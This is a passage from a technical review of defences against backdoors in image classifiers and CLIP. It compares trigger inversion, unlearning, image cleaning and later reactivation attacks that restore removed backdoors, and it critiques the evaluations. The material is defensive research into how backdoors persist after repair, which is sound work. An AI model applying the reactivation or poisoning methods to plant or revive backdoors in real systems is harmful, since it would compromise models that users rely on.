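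On the full ImageNet dataset of 1,000 classes, unlearning cut ASR from 99.6% to 4.2% for BadNets and from 96.1% to 2.8% for WaNet, and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. On CIFAR-10, unlearning also reduced ASR to between 1.0% and 2.8% for all-to-all versions of the five attacks. It worked for large triggers too, cutting ASR from 100% to 0.9% for a 15×15 patch, which covers 22% of a CIFAR-10 image, and to 0 for a chessboard pattern over the whole image.

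Benign accuracy fell most when the trigger was a natural object, in an experiment on MeGlass, a set of 47,917 photographs of 1,710 people with and without glasses. Unlearning reduced ASR from 100.0% to 2.9%, but it also reduced benign accuracy from 82.5% to 73.9%. The network may use the trigger's features to recognise people, in which case unlearning them would reduce accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that the defender had too little data to fine-tune a face-recognition network, since its 5% share was about 1,900 photographs, or roughly one per person.

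ASR also doesn't measure whether triggered images get their correct labels back, since a network can go from misclassifying a triggered truck as "airplane" to misclassifying it as "ship". Fine-tuning defences have persistent trouble restoring correct labels and weaken when clean data is scarce, according to *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*. Xu, Huang and colleagues report only BA and ASR.

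### Cleaning the images instead

BTI-DBF (P) leaves the suspect network unchanged and trains a second generator, $\hat G_\psi$, to remove triggers from images before the network receives them. For each clean image, Xu, Huang and colleagues minimise the sum of a purification loss $L_p$ and a benign loss $L_b$:

$$L_p=L\big(f(\hat G_\psi(G_\theta(x))),y\big)+\|S_a(x)-S_a(\hat G_\psi(G_\theta(x)))\|+\|x-\hat G_\psi(G_\theta(x))\|$$

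$$L_b=L\big(f(\hat G_\psi(x)),y\big)+\|S_a(x)-S_a(\hat G_\psi(x))\|+\|x-\hat G_\psi(x)\|$$

The purification loss requires that an image with a generated trigger, once cleaned, gets its correct label and matches the original image in features and pixels. The benign loss requires the same of images that never had a trigger. Without the benign loss, benign accuracy dropped sharply in a BadNets test, since the cleaning generator could distort the whole image.

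This method also runs for five rounds. From the second round on, the trigger generator optimises its objective on the features of images that have passed through the cleaner, so it searches for triggers that survive cleaning. On the BadNets network, repeating the method lowered the attack success rate from 16.3% to 1.2%.

Across the five attacks, ASR after cleaning was below 4% on CIFAR-10, at most 1.1% on traffic signs and at most 9.4% on the ImageNet subset. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 5.4 points, usually more than with unlearning, and every image must pass through an extra network. But cleaning also lets the defender detect attacks in use, by flagging any image whose label changes after cleaning. On CIFAR-10, this flagged 93.7% to 99.0% of triggered images, depending on the attack, and at least 91.5% of flagged images carried a trigger.

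### A rerun by another team

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF (U) against plain fine-tuning and the repair step of their own method, BAN. BAN's repair needs no triggered images. It computes the weight noise $\delta$ and $\xi$ as BAN's detector does, then trains the network to give correct labels despite it:

$$\min_{w,b}\;L\big(f(x;w,b),y\big)+\lambda_2\,L\big(f(x;(1+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b),y\big)$$

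The experiments used $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and 25 epochs of fine-tuning on 5% of the training data. Plain fine-tuning used the same settings without the noise term.

| BA / ASR (%) | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF (U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.4 / 99.4 | 92.9 / 87.8 | 91.3 / 13.1 | 92.1 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.6 / 100 | 93.1 / 100.0 | 91.9 / 100 | 92.7 / 4.1 |
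| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 93.6 / 99.4 | 93.1 / 1.1 | 90.3 / 4.9 | 92.1 / 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, IAD | 93.2 / 97.9 | 94.1 / 0.5 | 89.5 / 1.6 | 92.8 / 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BppAttack | 94.3 / 99.9 | 93.9 / 4.5 | 90.6 / 2.7 | 92.5 / 2.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 58.3 / 99.9 | 51.5 / 1.3 | 39.5 / 1.0 | 50.7 / 0.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, IAD | 58.5 / 99.3 | 51.9 / 1.7 | 38.8 / 0.6 | 50.0 / 0.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack | 60.6 / 99.9 | 57.7 / 0.2 | 46.8 / 0.4 | 57.7 / 0.1 |

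BTI-DBF (U) left 13.1% of BadNets triggers working, compared with 1.4% in the original experiments, and had no effect on the Blended backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, it removed the backdoors but reduced accuracy by 14 to 20 points.

Plain fine-tuning removed the WaNet and IAD backdoors and nearly removed BppAttack, so a low ASR after unlearning on these attacks is weak evidence that the generated triggers were accurate. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean data doesn't work because clean images don't activate the backdoor, but in their results this holds only for BadNets and Blended. Perhaps the WaNet and IAD backdoors share more neurons with normal classification, so fine-tuning disturbs them. Xu, Huang and colleagues didn't include plain fine-tuning in their comparison.

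All-to-all WaNet is an exception, where plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 18.0% and BTI-DBF (U) left 1.7%. BTI-DBF (U) did badly on a Swin transformer, which is not built mainly from convolutional layers. It left an ASR of 100.0% for BadNets and 61.2% for IAD, compared with 44.1% and 54.6% for plain fine-tuning. BAN left 2.9% and 9.8% for these two attacks, but 26.2% for Blended.

### What may explain the difference

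Mask collapse explains the Blended result well. If the mask is full, the best generator returns every image unchanged, so the triggered-image loss equals the clean-image loss, the feature distance is 0, and unlearning becomes ordinary fine-tuning. Consistent with this, BTI-DBF (U) and plain fine-tuning both left the Blended backdoor fully working in the rerun. Blended also had the fullest mask when Xu, Liu and colleagues measured one network per attack.

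BadNets fits this pattern less well. Its mask was 98% full, but unlearning still brought ASR far lower than plain fine-tuning did, so the generator must have found something useful in the small part of the features that the mask left out. Running the repair with BTI-DBF\*, the version with a penalty on mask size, would test this, but Xu, Liu and colleagues used that version only for detection.

The backdoors also differed. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the larger BadNets patch and stronger Blended noise from their detection tests, and trained for 200 epochs starting from a learning rate of 0.01. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained for 300 epochs starting from 0.1. Any of these differences could change how strongly a network learns its trigger, and neither team reports how much the repair results vary between networks trained in the same way.

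Another possible cause of the accuracy losses is that the network hadn't been trained on the defender's images. Xu, Liu and colleagues kept these images out of the training set, while Xu, Huang and colleagues drew theirs from the training samples and, for the main experiments, don't mention holding them out. If the network has already learned the images, their loss is close to zero and fine-tuning changes little. If the images are unfamiliar, the network has much more to fit, and 100 passes through a small set can make it overfit.

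The number of images alone can't explain the gap, because 5% of the data is 25 images per class on both Tiny-ImageNet and the original ImageNet subset. BTI-DBF (U) lost at most 4.1 points on that subset. In the rerun's 200-class ImageNet subset, the defender had 65 images per class and still lost between 11 and 14 points. Xu, Huang and colleagues report the largest loss on MeGlass, the dataset for which they say they kept the defence images out of training. These results fit the explanation, but the datasets differ in too many ways to prove it. A real defender is more likely to have images that the supplier never used, so the rerun's conditions seem closer to practice.

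### How exact the trigger must be

Much of the effort spent on separating features would be unnecessary if rough triggers were enough to repair a model. *Isolate Trigger* reports, without an experiment of its own, that unlearning cuts ASR below 30% even with randomly generated images as triggers, provided the defender knows the backdoored class. The figure is plausible, because BTI-DBF (U) without its mask left an ASR between 19% and 35% on four of five attacks. But a trigger that works on a quarter of images is still useful to an attacker.

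*Isolate Trigger* then argues that precise triggers give better repairs. It supports this by relating the average pixel difference between the reconstructed and real triggers to the ASR that remains after unlearning.

| Network and trigger | Average pixel difference | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, two patches | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Digits, one patch | 0.005 | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.022 | 0.13% |
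| Faces, CASSOCK's square | 0.071 | 0.22% |
| Digits, stripes | 0.229 | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, stripes | 0.290 | 2.60% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the pixel difference depends on trigger size as well as precision because it is averaged over the whole image. With a small patch, most pixels are unaffected in both the real and the reconstructed trigger, so the average is low even if the patch itself is wrong. Full-image stripes don't lower the average in this way, and they may be harder to unlearn for other reasons. All six repairs also succeeded, with less than 3% of triggers still working.

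A fairer test keeps the network and the repair procedure fixed and changes only the trigger. Comparing BTI-DBF with and without its mask comes close to this. For BadNets, adding the mask lowered the feature distance only slightly but cut the ASR after unlearning from 35.1% to 1.4%. For Blended, adding the mask slightly increased the feature distance, but the repair still improved. Closeness to the real trigger, at least as measured by feature distance, is therefore a poor predictor of how well unlearning works. Whether the generated images activate the backdoor seems to matter more, since only then can fine-tuning change the weights responsible for it.

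### Inversion and repair in CLIP

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, ran a more direct comparison on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions. CLIP's image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$ turn pictures and texts into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the text, such as "a photo of a mushroom", whose vector is closest to the picture's. Any text can serve as a label, so a defender can't search through all possible targets as Neural Cleanse does.

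InverTune finds the backdoor's target by adding a universal adversarial perturbation to clean images and choosing the label whose share of the predictions grows most. In a CLIP model with a backdoor aimed at "mushroom", that label's share rose by about 97 percentage points, while the next largest increase, for the similar class "agaric", was about 2. Universal perturbations mislead other inversion methods, but they are useful here because they tend to push images towards the backdoor's target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that clean networks can also have a dominant label, so this step identifies a target only if the model has a backdoor.

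InverTune next reconstructs a mask and pattern over the pixels, as Neural Cleanse does. With $\tilde x$ as the altered image, the main loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(E_I(\tilde x),E_T(y_t))/T\big)}{\sum_i\exp\big(s(E_I(\tilde x),E_T(y_i))/T\big)}$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss for the target $y_t$, with similarities to the label texts $y_i$ as the class scores. Three penalties limit how far the image's vector moves, how different the image looks and how large the mask is. In tests, the reconstructed triggers produced the target label on 76% to 91% of images.

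InverTune repairs the model by changing only a small part of the network. It compares average activations on clean and triggered images and selects the layers where the relative difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Within those layers, it groups neurons by their reaction to the trigger and fine-tunes the group that the backdoor affects. One loss makes these neurons respond similarly to clean and triggered images, and another keeps the similarity between clean images and texts close to its original value. Without the second loss, the repair destroyed the model, reducing ASR to 0.004% and accuracy to 0.12%.

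Sun and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images overall, but only 64 for the repair. They compared InverTune with plain fine-tuning, with the defence PAR, and with a version of InverTune that skips inversion and unlearns the universal perturbation directly. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP. The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images and attack success rate (ASR).

| Accuracy / ASR (%) | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | PAR | Universal perturbation | InverTune |
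|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.2 / 87.7 | 54.1 / 33.7 | 53.6 / 6.0 | 55.6 / 23.2 | 56.1 / 0.0 |
| Blended | 58.7 / 96.4 | 54.6 / 64.1 | 54.2 / 0.2 | 53.5 / 89.9 | 53.5 / 0.1 |
| WaNet | 58.6 / 96.2 | 54.6 / 58.4 | 53.9 / 4.5 | 52.3 / 25.7 | 54.8 / 0.1 |
| BadCLIP | 58.3 / 98.4 | 54.2 / 86.0 | 51.0 / 17.8 | 52.0 / 54.3 | 55.3 / 0.5 |

Unlearning the universal perturbation left between 23% and 90% of triggers working, even though the perturbation had correctly identified the target label. Sun and colleagues found that images with the perturbation lie far from triggered images in feature space, so the two produce the target label through different features. At least in CLIP, then, knowing the target label is not enough to repair the model well.

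The generated trigger didn't have to be an exact copy of the original, however. InverTune's fixed mask and pattern cannot reproduce WaNet's warping, but its trigger still produced the target label on 90.8% of images, and unlearning it cut ASR to 0.1%.

InverTune also reduced BadCLIP's ASR to between 1.0% and 1.5% for three other target labels, and to at most 1.0% on three other image encoders. Accuracy fell more on the two encoders that use transformers. On one of them, ViT-B/16, it dropped from 66.8% to 59.8%, while plain fine-tuning kept accuracy at 63.0% but left an ASR of 83.8%.

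## What can remain after unlearning

An ASR of 1% after a repair shows that the attacker's original trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may still be there. A different change to the image might activate it, or it might return when someone trains the network further. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though their results mean little unless the same test finds no backdoor in a clean network.

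### Other ways into the same backdoor

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argued in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that a backdoor gives control to anyone who can examine the network, not only the attacker. They worked with patch triggers on ImageNet and TrojAI networks. They made each network robust to small perturbations, then computed large adversarial changes to images on the robust version. On backdoored networks, the resulting images contained bright spots of colour, mostly in the colours of the trigger. A person then cropped a spot, or copied its colour, to make a new patch. Patches made from a handful of images worked on other test images about as well as the original trigger, and sometimes better. The same procedure failed on clean networks, so the patches depended on the backdoor.

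Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about repaired networks in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They argue that poisoning creates a region in feature space, and that any image whose features fall inside it gets the target label. Because the feature extractor compresses a whole image into a few hundred numbers, many different changes to the image can move its features into that region. Unlearning one trigger blocks one of these changes, but the others, which they call alternative triggers, still work.

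Their formal definition of the region is too broad for this purpose because it includes all features to which the classifier head assigns the target label. If that label is "airplane", the region includes the features of real airplanes and of any image adversarially perturbed to be classified as an airplane. A clean network also has such a region. Supporting the claim requires some way to identify the part of the region that the trigger uses.

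### The backdoor direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues do this with a direction in feature space. They take clean images that the network classifies correctly, add the original trigger to each, and average the features of the two sets. The features here are the 512 values left after the network averages each map of its last convolutional layer. The backdoor direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

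$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

In the earlier three-feature example, the trigger moves an image's features from $(2,1,0)$ to $(2,1,4)$, so $d=(0,0,1)$. Moving the clean image's features a fraction $\alpha$ of the way gives $(2,1,4\alpha)$. The label changes once $4\alpha$ exceeds the correct class's score of 3, which happens when $\alpha > 3/4$.

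The interpolation test does the same with a real network, a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. Moving the features of 100 clean images along $d$ raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to 90% at $\alpha=0.6$ and almost 100% at $\alpha=1$, where it stayed up to $\alpha=1.5$. One direction, averaged over many images, is therefore enough to reproduce the trigger's effect.

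This is a weak test, because $d$ is by construction the average shift from the clean images to images that get the target label. It also doesn't show that $d$ differs from the shift towards ordinary airplanes. Comparing $d$ with the difference between clean airplanes and clean images of other classes would have tested this. Whether the two shifts differ may depend on the attack, since in the CSO experiments IAD triggers moved images towards the target class's features, while BadNets and WaNet triggers did not.

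### Probing repaired networks

To look for alternative triggers, Abad, Franch and colleagues start from a clean image and search for a small change that both raises the probability of the target label and moves the features along $d$. They limit how much each colour value in the image can change.

They ran this probe on CIFAR-10 networks repaired with either BAN's fine-tuning under weight noise or neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes the backdoored network so that its layers respond to the same parts of an image as those of a clean "teacher" network.

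| Success rate after repair (%) | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN, original trigger | 11.7 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 21.1 |
| BAN, probe | 80.9 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| NAD, original trigger | 8.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| NAD, probe | 63.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 85.0 |

In these experiments, a rate of about 10% means the trigger has no effect. Clean networks gave the same rate, presumably because the test images include some of the target class. Only the IAD trigger after BAN's repair still partly worked. The probe succeeded at least 63% of the time, and the researchers conclude that both repairs removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

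### The missing clean network

That conclusion holds only if the probe fails on networks that never had a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues found that the original triggers had no effect on clean networks, but they didn't run the probe on those networks.

The size of the allowed change matters here, but the paper doesn't state which limit applies to the repaired networks. Each colour value could change by up to 32 of its 255 levels in the main experiments, while the appendix gives 8 as the default. The IAD results suggest the limit was 32, because at a limit of 8, ordinary targeted perturbations, which aim at the target label and ignore $d$, worked on only 22% of images in the IAD network even before any repair.

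| Success on unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks (%) | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbation, limit 8 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 22.3 |
| Ordinary perturbation, limit 32 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Probe along $d$, limit 32 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 92.4 |

The probe never outperforms the ordinary perturbations, including on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Abad, Franch and colleagues accept that an ordinary perturbation may reach the target label by a shortcut unrelated to the backdoor, and they use $d$ to rule this out. But the probe rewards movement along $d$ without requiring it. For the repaired networks, they report how often the probe succeeded but not how closely it followed $d$.

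The probe also computes a new change for every image, whereas a planted trigger is dangerous because the attacker can put it on any image without further work. Someone who has the network's weights and can optimise each image separately can usually fool a clean network too. The researchers say that finding a single alternative trigger that works on many images would be the strongest evidence for their view, but they leave that search to future work.

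One of their results does suggest that backdoors affect these perturbations. On Tiny-ImageNet at a limit of 8, ordinary perturbations moved 91.5% of images to the target label in the network with a Blended backdoor, 50.6% with WaNet, 34.5% with BadNets and 10.7% with IAD. The networks had the same architecture and target label, so ordinary adversarial weakness alone should have given similar figures. But the comparison included no clean network, so we can't tell which of the four are unusually weak. It also included no repaired networks.

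### What a clean network does under a similar attack

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) did include clean networks. Its re-activation attack looks for one small perturbation that makes the original trigger work again after a repair when added to images carrying that trigger. The perturbation could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 levels. The table compares the re-activation attack's results on clean networks with its average results across several backdoor attacks and repairs.

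| Success of the perturbed trigger (%) | Clean networks | Repaired networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.8 | 71.0 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, most of the effect does not come from a surviving backdoor. The average for repaired networks is also too high, because it includes repairs that hadn't worked. Neural Cleanse had left four of the seven backdoors with an ASR of at least 97%. Leaving out Neural Cleanse and NAD, which also often failed, lowers the average to 92.2%, 7 points above the clean networks. When the attacker could only query the network, networks repaired by the other four methods averaged 58.5%, against 57.0% for clean networks. The 31-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet is better evidence that something survives.

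If one perturbation of 13 levels works on 85% of images in a clean network, perturbing each image separately by up to 32 levels would probably work on nearly all of them. By that standard, success rates of 63% to 87% after BAN and NAD are not high.

Zhu and colleagues also measured what remains without attacking the network. They found the neurons that react most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered images across networks. Let $S_{D,A}$ be the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network in one layer, and $S_{C,A}$ the similarity between a clean and the backdoored network. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over the $N$ layers of

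$$\frac{S_{D,A}-S_{C,A}}{S_{A,A}-S_{C,A}}$$

where $S_{A,A}$ is the backdoored network's similarity to itself. The result is 0 for a clean network and 1 for an unrepaired one. If $S_{D,A}$ is 0.8, $S_{C,A}$ is 0.3 and $S_{A,A}$ is 1, the coefficient is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. It stayed well above 0 after every repair, including those that had cut ASR almost to nothing. In most cases, the perturbed trigger also worked better on networks with a higher coefficient.

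### Unlearning the real trigger and substitutes

Abad, Franch and colleagues also tested unlearning by fine-tuning networks for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the original trigger and their correct labels. This brought the trigger's success rate close to chance for every attack except IAD. The probe still succeeded, but again they had no clean network for comparison.

They then unlearned substitutes, as BTI-DBF (U) does with its generated triggers. They fine-tuned the network on correctly labeled images altered by the probe, then ran the probe again. The paper is confusing about the outcome. It says in one sentence that unlearning largely failed to remove "the original trigger", with an ASR still above 95% for three attacks, but the appendix shows that these figures are for the probe's own perturbations. The paper doesn't report whether unlearning the substitutes stopped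 the original trigger, which a defender with an inverted trigger would want to know.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, limit 8 (%) | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbations, before unlearning | 98.2 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 22.3 |
| Perturbations used for unlearning, afterwards | 97.7 | 95.7 | 99.3 | 17.8 |
| New perturbations, after unlearning | 97.2 | 95.1 | 99.0 | 10.4 |

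Unlearning changed almost nothing. The paper describes IAD as a partial exception, but perturbations of this size rarely worked on that network even before unlearning. The paper attributes the failure to the size of the backdoor region, since the probe can find another trigger after the network has unlearned one. That doesn't explain why the perturbations used in the fine-tuning still worked afterward. Ordinary adversarial weakness fits the results better, because five epochs are enough to unlearn a fixed patch, but perturbations made separately for each image may have no common pattern to unlearn.

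### Bringing the backdoor back with a few images

The clearest evidence about BTI-DBF (U) comes from Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the target label: five for BadNets, one for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack and ten for SSBA, whose faint trigger differs for each image. They had to use so few because a clean network can learn a backdoor too, and ten BadNets images would have been enough to raise its ASR considerably. Each table cell gives ASR before and after this fine-tuning.

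| ASR (%), before → after | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Unlearning the real trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| BTI-DBF (U) | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100.0 |

BTI-DBF (U) stopped all four triggers, including the Blended trigger it failed to remove in the rerun by Xu, Liu and colleagues. But retuning on five images fully restored the BadNets backdoor, and one image was enough to restore Blended. A clean network learned almost nothing from the same images, so the repaired networks must have kept part of the backdoor. Four repairs that use pruning or fine-tuning without inverted triggers did no better, with ASR between 55% and 100% after retuning. The remaining backdoor matters most when users continue to train a repaired network on data that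 an attacker can reach.

Min and colleagues then tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing the weights. They trained a generator to add small changes to an image so that the repaired network responds as the retuned one would. The first version also worked on clean networks, a problem the probe along $d$ may share. They therefore penalised changes that worked on a network that had unlearned the real trigger, which they used as a stand-in for a clean one. With this penalty, adding the changes to triggered images raised ASR on repaired networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. The penalty partly guarantees the small effect on clean networks, but not the large effect on repaired ones.

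To see why unlearning the real trigger held up better, they mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the original backdoored one. After most repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After unlearning the real trigger, ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The usual repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the network is still close to the backdoored one.

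Their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the network further away. It uses BTI-DBF's generated triggers and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|};\,x\Big),\,y\right)\right]$$

where $W$ stands for the current weights, $W_0$ for those of the backdoored network, and $\rho$ for the size of a step back towards $W_0$. Each update thus corrects a version of the network in which the backdoor is stronger. After retuning, ASR was between 2.7% and 8.3% for the four attacks, and clean accuracy was 1 to 3 points below that of the backdoored networks.

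Min and colleagues blame the weakness of BTI-DBF (U) on its inexact triggers. PAM used the same kind of triggers and came close to unlearning the real one, which suggests that the fine-tuning procedure matters at least as much. Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. But they found that values above 0.3 made little difference, and they suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed level, such as 92%.

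### How papers evaluate removal

Few papers test repairs this closely. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences. The papers reported ASR for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but accuracy on clean images for only 48% and 39%. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence. Nearly three-quarters used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about a fifth used the full ImageNet.

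Most of the papers also don't discuss what a defence does to a network without a backdoor, although the share that does has grown. Running a defence on a clean network is a different control from probing one, and it matters for trigger inversion because a false alarm leads the defender to repair a clean network. In their own experiments, Abad, Krček and colleagues ran 15 defences with default settings. On clean CIFAR-100 networks, which had an average accuracy of about 80%, NAD reduced accuracy to 68.3% and I-BAU to 39.6%. On clean ImageNet networks, both left it below 2%. The researchers acknowledge that tuning would probably have helped, but a defender who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has only clean accuracy to tune on.

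They also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of the training images poisoned. Clean accuracy barely changed between runs for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. They didn't test BTI-DBF (U) in this experiment. If its results vary as much, chance could explain part of the gap between the 1.1% that Min and colleagues measured for BadNets and the 13.1% in the rerun by Xu, Liu and colleagues.
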